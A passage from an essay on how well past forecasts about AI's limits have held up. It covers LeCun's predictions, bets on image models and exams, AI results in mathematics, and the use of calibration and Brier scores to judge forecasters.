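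In 2008, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that machines would pass human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Mitchell included this forecast among her examples of overconfidence. Whether it came true depends on the definition of human-level AI, but it was a much better guide to the 2020s than most researchers' forecasts at the time.

### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a prediction that was much easier to check. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he described pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

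LeCun's prediction about scaling had failed by the end of that year, when ChatGPT could answer the question. It had not simply learned the answer from the interview, because most of its training text was older. LeCun was probably right that people seldom write down that objects move with tables. But they do write about waiters carrying glasses on trays and cups that spill when someone bumps the table, and a model trained to predict such stories can learn what they have in common. Bar-Hillel had made much the same mistake in assuming that a machine could use only facts that somebody had entered.

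He still makes the general argument. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he says that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to train the largest language models, but that a small child has already taken in about as much raw information through vision. He usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about two million bytes a second travel from the eyes to the brain, for a total of roughly 115 trillion bytes. He concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text".

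LeCun's comparison exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is almost the same as the next, and because people who are blind from birth have plenty of common sense. It still gives a plausible reason why robots lag so far behind chatbots. His prediction may never get a fair test, since companies now train their leading models on pictures and sound as well as text. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks language models work well.

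LeCun also argued against the whole approach of writing one word after another. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that models which work this way would not lead to superhuman intelligence, partly because errors build up. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words stays on course about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 words almost never does.

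The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models that reason in writing often detect errors in their reasoning and go back, so they can write tens of thousands of words on a hard problem and do better than if they had answered immediately. The argument is stronger when a mistake is hard to detect or impossible to undo, as when an agent deletes the wrong file.

### The bet on image composition

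Some people who disagreed about deep learning bet money on it, which forced them to agree on terms. The best-known bet concerned compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they fit together. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words, but early image models tended to draw the astronaut on top for both. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus explains that when he said AI had hit a wall, he meant compositionality more than anything else.

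Scott Alexander thought that these mistakes would disappear with "a few months of future research". According to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a reader named Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on whether an image model could handle five prompts within three years. One prompt asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. A model had to get at least three of the prompts right, with ten tries at each, according to Surge AI, which later judged the bet.

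| Date | Image model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Failed |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander said he had won, but independent judges disagreed |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney | Failed |
| Around the end of 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Four of five in an unofficial test |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Passed |

The failures in January 2024 were narrow. Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 drew a cat in a top hat correctly in nine images out of ten, but drew orange basketballs when prompted for red ones and could not draw a fox wearing lipstick. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the only prompt Imagen 3 still failed was the one with the raven and its key.

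Alexander won the bet, as he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, but only in its last month. His guess of a few months was far too optimistic, and others made the same mistake. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) opened in December 2022, and the 85 people who answered it put the chance at 90 per cent. No model won that year, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.81, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 per cent.

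Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet on its terms but denied that anyone had solved compositionality. The terms were generous, since a model that draws a prompt correctly only one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. The bet therefore tested whether a model could ever produce such a picture, and provided little evidence of whether a customer could rely on it.

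Image models have kept improving since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture made by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican, and a horse rides the astronaut. Vitor's view that the problem was as hard as human-level AI was wrong for pictures of this kind, unless human-level AI has already arrived.

### Exams and a list of ten tasks

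In *AI Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception. Shortly after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics exam, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams by 30 January 2029. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

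Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan describes his "surprise and no small dismay" at the result in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He reasonably suspected that his blog post about the exam was in the training data, so he tried GPT-4 on a new exam that autumn. It scored 74 out of 90, well above the 50 needed for an A (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

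The bet stays open until 2029, but Caplan is very likely to lose. His base rate might be accurate for new technologies in general, but it didn't reflect how fast this one was improving. He could have found that out by giving his exam to GPT-3 as well.

Barnett's own forecast was too cautious. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes his and Tamay Besiroglu's bet that at most one of a list of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. They lost because models passed the thresholds for a set of competition problems and for the Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody had a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, which was also on the list.

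The third bet is still undecided. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to charity; if he wins, Marcus will give $2,000. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91 per cent. In early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17 per cent chance.

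Several of the tasks look achievable or done, such as answering questions about a new novel, learning an unfamiliar video game, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. But three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails at all three, even if it manages the other seven. As a reader told Marcus and Brundage, few people can do any of these three things, so Marcus could win the bet even if machines become far more general than he expected.

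Marcus also offered bets against overconfident forecasts. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's prediction that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. That prediction is still open. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and he would have won.

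### Do models only recombine what they have seen?

Many critics have said that a language model can only rearrange material from its training data. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof of a problem nobody has solved cannot be in the training data, and a computer can check whether a proposed proof is correct.

The first evidence came from exams with hidden answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a test called FrontierMath, whose hardest part, Tier 4, has problems that mathematicians wrote to be as difficult as research. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI had paid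 for the original FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic could still wonder how new the questions were.

That doubt does not apply to open problems. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes had come on problems posed by one man, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases, and they rate at least three as "Fields Medal level", after the most famous prize in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Pagel (2026)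 describes the computer-checked version of the proof, which is 17 million lines long, in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen. Of the top 100, AI or people working with it had resolved 32 in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

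Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, and djbinder found about the same share among AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These counts do not support the common reply that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where it can try many cases until one breaks the rule.

Whether this refutes the claim about recombination depends on what counts as recombining. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two completely unrelated problems, along with two papers that had used it. The model had not invented the trick but had found two new uses for it, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He also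 repeated an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing.

If using a known trick in a new place is only recombination, then so is most of what human mathematicians do, and the claim no longer predicts what AI will be unable to do. If the claim meant that models could not solve important problems that nobody had solved before, it was wrong.

A narrower version of the prediction remains plausible. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. This is a fair point, though it may take decades to learn whether a new question was profound. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without that ability.

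This limit is also much smaller than the ones critics used to name. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems.

### Can a model learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made one of the most influential recent arguments for longer forecasts. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that employees are valuable mainly because they build up knowledge of the work and learn from their mistakes, and that language models don't do this. He compared working with the models to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student. He argued that no student would learn to play well this way, however good the notes were.

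The comparison describes how most models work. Training sets the strengths of a model's connections, which then stay fixed. The model can use what is in the current conversation, and a company can save notes for it to read next time, but a correction does not change the model itself. Developers could keep training it on each day's work, but new training can damage what the model already knows, and it is often unclear which actions to reinforce. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories fits Patel's description.

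Patel saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would learn on the job as easily as people do by 2032. In an interview on the Limitless podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 per cent. He argued that AI was limited by a lack of generality, but he did not claim that the limit was permanent.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen models go from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium problem in 2026, and he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best. Mathematicians value a new theory for its own sake, but an AI company only needs to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, which it can measure. He also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined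 tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of its use of AI.

On this argument, models don't need to learn on the job first, because if they can do AI research, they can look for a way to give later models that ability. This might be harder than finding proofs, because a computer can check most proofs fairly quickly, while testing whether a new training recipe improves the largest models can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. OpenAI's model solved only about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried in October, and a company cannot afford thousands of failed training runs at full size, though it can afford many small ones.

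The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, though he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. He and Besiroglu had explained their reasons the year before in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where they compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. That required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as extra horsepower, and they think very smart AI systems will likewise be one part of a much larger change.

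Erdil also argues that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people with ideas. How much this matters depends on how well one can replace the other. If progress grows with the square root of ideas times computing power, a hundred times as many ideas on the same computers would make progress ten times as fast. If every idea needs its own large experiment, the extra ideas would not speed up progress at all. Researchers don't know which is closer to the truth, and this accounts for much of the gap between 2030 and 2040.

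Both forecasts are too recent to judge. They also differ less than they appear to, since under either one, machines would do nearly all human work within the careers of people now in their thirties.

### Unreliable answers and uneven ability

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning worked well as an approximation but that people often could not fully trust its answers. That is still true of the best models. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's October release, the company had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, together about 5 per cent of the results. Human mathematicians make such mistakes too, and a computer had already checked 42 per cent of the proofs completely. An error rate of 5 per cent would be much more serious in medical advice or a biography, where no program can check every line.

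How easily answers can be checked also helps to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. Companies now train models by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing what works, which is easiest when a computer can mark the attempts, as in mathematics and programming. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, argued that real-world tasks do not fit this kind of training. He also said that good writing depends on imagining what a reader is thinking, which AI still did badly. In this version of the critics' case, models will fall behind where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one, whether or not the task is new to them, and this prediction has held up better than the older ones.

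Ability can be uneven even within one subject, as the mathematician Daniel Litt argued early in 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. At the time, he considered Olympiad problems a fair guide to what models could do. Models have since gone far beyond that, but a model that can settle a famous conjecture still fails at most of the open problems it tries. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, told Patel that people working with AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that forecast, but OpenAI's October results fit it less well because each took the model about three hours of ordinary computing.

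Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists Marcus's new predictions for 2029. He expects "pure" language models still to hallucinate and make stupid errors. That will be hard to prove wrong, because a model that looks things up or checks its work with another program may no longer count as pure. His prediction that driverless taxis will be common by 2029, but available in fewer than half of the world's cities with more than 100,000 people, is much easier to score.

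## Why is it hard to know how much confidence such reassurances deserve?

Marcus's forecast about driverless taxis will turn out clearly right or wrong in 2029, but a single correct forecast could be luck. To know how far to trust someone who says machines won't be able to do a job, we would need many of that person's earlier forecasts, each with a probability and a known result. Hardly anyone who has made a generality argument has left such a record, and even a good record can be misleading.

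### Calibration and the Brier score

To check someone's calibration, you gather all the forecasts they gave a probability of, say, 80 per cent and count how many came true. The forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent did, and if the proportion that came true also matches the stated probability at other levels of confidence.

Checking whether a forecaster's confidence is justified takes a lot of forecasts. Suppose someone always claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right only 80 per cent of the time. Over 20 forecasts, they still have about a one in five chance of getting 18 or more right and so looking as reliable as they claim.

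The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, sums up a set of forecasts in one number. In the formula, p is the probability given and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Zero is a perfect score, and someone who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Because errors are squared, people do best on average by giving the probability they believe. If you think an event has a 70 per cent chance, you can expect a score of 0.21 if you say so and 0.30 if you say 100 per cent to sound confident.

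### How small risks add up

The four premises of a generality argument all have to be true, so small risks to each of them add up. Suppose a job is thought to be safe because machines lack some ability. In this invented example, there is a 20 per cent chance that machines gain the ability in the next ten years, a 30 per cent chance that the job never needed it, and a 20 per cent chance that employers reorganise the work so that machines can manage without it. If these possibilities are independent, the chance that none of them is true is only about 45 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8), even though each is unlikely and someone who considers them one at a time may dismiss all three.

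The risks may not be independent. If no two can be true together, they add up to 70 per cent, and the job has only a 30 per cent chance of staying safe. If they overlap as much as possible, that chance is 70 per cent. So a forecaster who has estimated each risk correctly but has not thought about how they are connected can't say whether the job is more likely to be safe or unsafe.

Such reassurances also become less reliable over longer periods. Whether the job needs the ability does not change over time, but each decade brings a new risk that machines will gain it and a new risk that employers will reorganise. If those two risks stay at 20 per cent a decade, the job's chance of staying safe for thirty years is 0.8³ × 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 18 per cent. The same reassurance can therefore be reasonable for someone about to retire but bad for a school-leaver.

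### Why "not yet" is usually right

Someone can also build up a good record without knowing anything about machines. Suppose a forecaster takes 20 feats that machines can't yet do and gives each a 90 per cent chance of staying undone for five years. Machines then manage two of them. The 18 correct forecasts score 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each, so the Brier score is (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 20, or 0.09. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because exactly 90 per cent of the feats stayed undone.

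A second forecaster studies the 20 feats and notices that two look within reach. She gives those two a 50 per cent chance of staying undone and the other 18 a 98 per cent chance. Her score is about 0.025, 72 per cent lower than the first forecaster's 0.09. (These figures are invented too.) Unlike the first forecaster, she could tell the feats apart, but you wouldn't learn this from the first forecaster's record alone. A score of 0.09 can look excellent, so it needs to be compared with what a constant answer would have earned.

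Even someone certain that machines would do none of the 20 feats would have scored 0.10, only slightly worse than the constant forecast of 90 per cent. When most feats stay undone, overconfidence barely worsens the score until machines achieve several at about the same time.

The problem is worse for forecasts that people repeat every year. If machines take over a job in the twentieth year, someone who says each January that it won't happen this year will be right 19 times out of 20, but wrong in the year that matters most to the people doing the job.

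One objection to giving Hubert Dreyfus much credit for his 1965 report is that he predicted AI researchers would fail at nearly everything they hoped to do soon. He may therefore have been only a baseline predictor, like a program that sorts cases into two classes by always choosing the more common one. If three-quarters of the cases belong to that class, the program is right 75 per cent of the time without having learned to tell the classes apart.

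The best reply is that Dreyfus named the right obstacles. Armstrong and colleagues mention ambiguity, context and the unconscious processes that people use to recognise objects. Someone who knows nothing can predict that machines will stay limited, but guessing the reasons is much harder. If there had been ten plausible obstacles in 1965 and three were real, someone choosing three at random would have had a 1 in 120 chance of picking the right ones.

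The history is less clear-cut than that, because people now decide which obstacles were "the right ones" with hindsight. Dreyfus was also wrong to distrust heuristics, the rules of thumb that let a program ignore unpromising possibilities. The reply is still convincing for his forecasts of the 1960s, but less convincing for his claim that digital computers were near their limit, since the obstacles he named were obstacles to one way of programming them.

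When forecasters name an obstacle, rather than only saying "not yet", people also know when to change their minds. If a forecaster says machines can't translate because they can't use context, and machines then learn to use context, everyone can see that the forecast has lost its support.

This would have been hard to see in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that readers had good grounds for doubting Dreyfus, an outsider who contradicted the people building the machines. In his favour, he knew the AI research well and made many claims that events could prove wrong. Both are worth looking for in a critic, but plenty of critics who meet both standards turn out to be mistaken.

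### Thirty tasks and one missing ability

Suppose that, for each of thirty tasks, there is a 5 per cent chance that machines will be able to do it within ten years. The expected number of tasks is 1.5, whether the risks are independent or all thirty tasks depend on one ability that machines lack. If the risks are independent, there is about a 79 per cent chance that machines will be able to do at least one of the tasks. If everything depends on the one ability, there is a 95 per cent chance that they will be able to do none of them and a 5 per cent chance that they will be able to do all thirty.

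| | Independent risks | One missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks that fall | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that none falls | 21% | 95% |
| Chance that all thirty fall | Practically zero | 5% |

Now suppose that ten years pass and people still do all thirty tasks. If the risks were independent, this is good evidence that they were small, because with a 20 per cent risk for each task, the chance of people still doing all thirty would have been only about one in 800. But if all the tasks depended on one ability, a 20 per cent risk would have left an 80 per cent chance of the same result, so the thirty correct predictions count as about one observation.

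The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of another success after n successes in a row, when nothing else is known. The rule puts the chance at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 97 per cent after thirty successes and 67 per cent after one.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate that n related observations are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always have the same outcome. Even with a modest correlation of 0.3, thirty predictions are equivalent to only about three independent ones.

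Something like this happened with language. In 2015, a sceptic could have listed drafting contracts, answering customers' questions, writing software and summarising reports as four separate jobs that machines couldn't do. All four turned out to depend heavily on using language flexibly, and machines became good at all of them within a few years. Machines didn't learn to do plumbing or nursing along with them, so human work doesn't all depend on a single ability. But the physical jobs may all depend on another ability that machines lack. If so, people still doing plumbing, nursing and housework is closer to one piece of evidence that machines will stay limited than to three.

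### Missing dates and famous quotations

Most of the reassurances in this history had no date or no clear measure, so people have to turn them into testable claims before scoring them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain how to do this and show how much of the original claim can be lost. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem makes machine intelligence impossible. Armstrong and Sotala suggest replacing this with the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for people who program advanced AI. The weaker claim is easier to test and more likely to be true, but it would not reassure anyone worried about losing a job.

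Another of their examples is a mathematical argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible situation. The argument doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms every person in every situation people will ever face, although it sounds like a proof that general machines can't exist. Armstrong and Sotala also warn that anyone who rewrites a claim may be tempted to broaden an opponent's prediction until it is false, or to narrow a friend's until it is true.

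Descriptions of the present cause a similar problem, because readers easily take them for forecasts. In an article about AI's first successes with Erdős's problems, Scientific American said AI was "still nowhere near" being able to solve major open problems in mathematics. This described the models of the time, but a mathematician could easily have read it as a reason not to worry for years.

The predictions that people remember are not a fair sample either. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane with room for ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." People repeat such remarks because they were so wrong, and nobody collects the remarks of engineers who correctly doubted that we would all have flying cars. A list of famous reassurances will therefore make reassurances look less reliable than they are.

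Famous optimistic forecasts have the same problem, and some of the quotations are doubtful. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that people often omit the accompanying passage on comparative advantage when they quote Herbert Simon's forecast about machines doing any human work. In another popular quotation, from a 1970 Life magazine article, Marvin Minsky predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying between offices, although one of its builders said the reporter had never seen it running.

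More careful forecasts from the period are much less well known. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, perhaps for 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Some forecasts are never recorded. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives an example in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People who expect human-level AI only after 2050 may not mention it, so nobody counts them as having made a prediction. The group thinks this affects surveys less, because they also reach people who would not have volunteered an opinion.

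### Why experience helps so little

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed the conditions under which experts tend to judge well or badly. Armstrong and Sotala reproduce his table, and these are some of its rows in plainer words.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
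| They find out whether they were right | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective judgement |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it into parts |
| They have tools to help them decide | They have few such tools |

Weather forecasters work mostly under conditions that favour good expert judgement. They find out the next day whether they were right about rain, and can make thousands of forecasts in a career. Someone who predicts which jobs will survive for twenty years can check only two or three such predictions in a working life, and by then the machines are different. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favoured people who predict when human-level AI will arrive, which is that everyone expects them to make some mistakes.

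Forecasters can still do better by breaking a question into premises and estimating each one, or by practising on related questions that have quick answers. Armstrong and Sotala also recommend that experts write down their criteria as a simple model and accept its answer, since such models often do better than the experts who designed them. This works only if the criteria are right. A model that counted "requires persuasion" as protection against automation would have repeated that mistake for every job on the list.

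### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala also examined a set of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, which took some judgement because a phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a deadline or a range. When he read it as a range, he used the midpoint.

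The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Their standard deviation was 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The optimists' "about twenty years away" is therefore another constant answer, like "not yet", and anyone who happens to give it about twenty years before human-level AI arrives will seem to have foreseen it.

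The data did not fit the popular explanation that forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put its arrival within five years of that person's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument, but they had apparently read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including Hans Moravec, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

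When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54 per cent of the predictions from people working on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those from other AI researchers and 13 per cent of those from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Each group had few predictions, but the groups do look different. Kaj Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), a post with the same title as Grace's, but argued that there is still a case against trusting experts' dates, because the experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions failed, and it is hard to become an expert at the task. That is right, but it is a weaker conclusion than that expertise makes no difference.

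The differences between groups could come from knowledge or from selection. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out that people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed. Those working on AGI were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. Selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who expects AI to fail is more likely to write a book attacking it than someone with no strong opinion.

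The 95 predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of them came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people who had answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Even so, the median prediction may turn out to be more accurate than the wide spread suggests. In the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts' edited version of the collection, the median year by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not was 2037, which is within the range that well-informed people give today.

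### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala thought the reliability of a forecast depends on whether the goal takes grind or insight. Grind is progress that people can be confident of getting from hard work and money. Project managers can often estimate it well, at least for projects they are not directly involved in. Video game publishers often announce release dates that are too early, but seldom ridiculously so, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is an idea nobody has had yet, so it is hard to know how long it will take.

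As an example of insight, they asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They took the problem's age as a hint that a proof wasn't close, but thought any forecast would need very wide margins of error.

The proof that Alpöge found with Claude came fourteen years later, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The day after Alpöge announced it, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

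A rough base rate for such events did exist. According to AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, so half of those open today should be settled within a century. If the rate is constant, a conjecture's age doesn't help predict when it will be settled. A forecaster who used this rate in 2012 would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 9 per cent chance of being settled by late 2026. Events with a 9 per cent chance happen quite often, so a resolution by then would not by itself discredit the method.

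But the same half-life implies that about one problem in a list of 100 open conjectures should be solved every year and a half. In 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in six months. These problems had seemed to need separate insights, but one new technology helped to solve all 32.

AI may also be turning some kinds of insight into routine work. OpenAI could not have known which of the problems it tried in October its model would solve. But a company that has solved one in eleven can make a fair guess at how many of the next thousand similar problems it will solve, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing whose house will burn. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern less well. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from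 a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Many generality arguments depend on the claim that machines will need a new insight before they can do some job. That may be true, and it is a good reason to doubt anyone who gives an exact date. But it is little reassurance, because an insight nobody can predict could come next year or in fifty years.

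### Which way do forecasters err?

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction, so we can't simply correct for their errors. Recently, most have expected too little AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

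| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

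Todd had been more optimistic than most about the two tests. He explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that he did not know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores rise. When a model's score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so small early gains can be followed by much larger ones.

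The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI announced such a solution in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, so his Brier score on that question is 0.86.

These errors are closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than to several separate ones, because the same models did well on mathematics and programming and brought in the revenue. Eighteen months is also a short period. Although Todd and most other forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, they correctly expected little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

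Some people in this period erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI companies automating their own research within about two years. In February 2026, two of its authors reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Their error was much smaller than that of researchers who had expected a result that came in 2026 to take until 2054.

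Older forecasts clearly tended to be too optimistic. By 1970 I. J. Good had moved his forecast from 1978 to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser concludes that such hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

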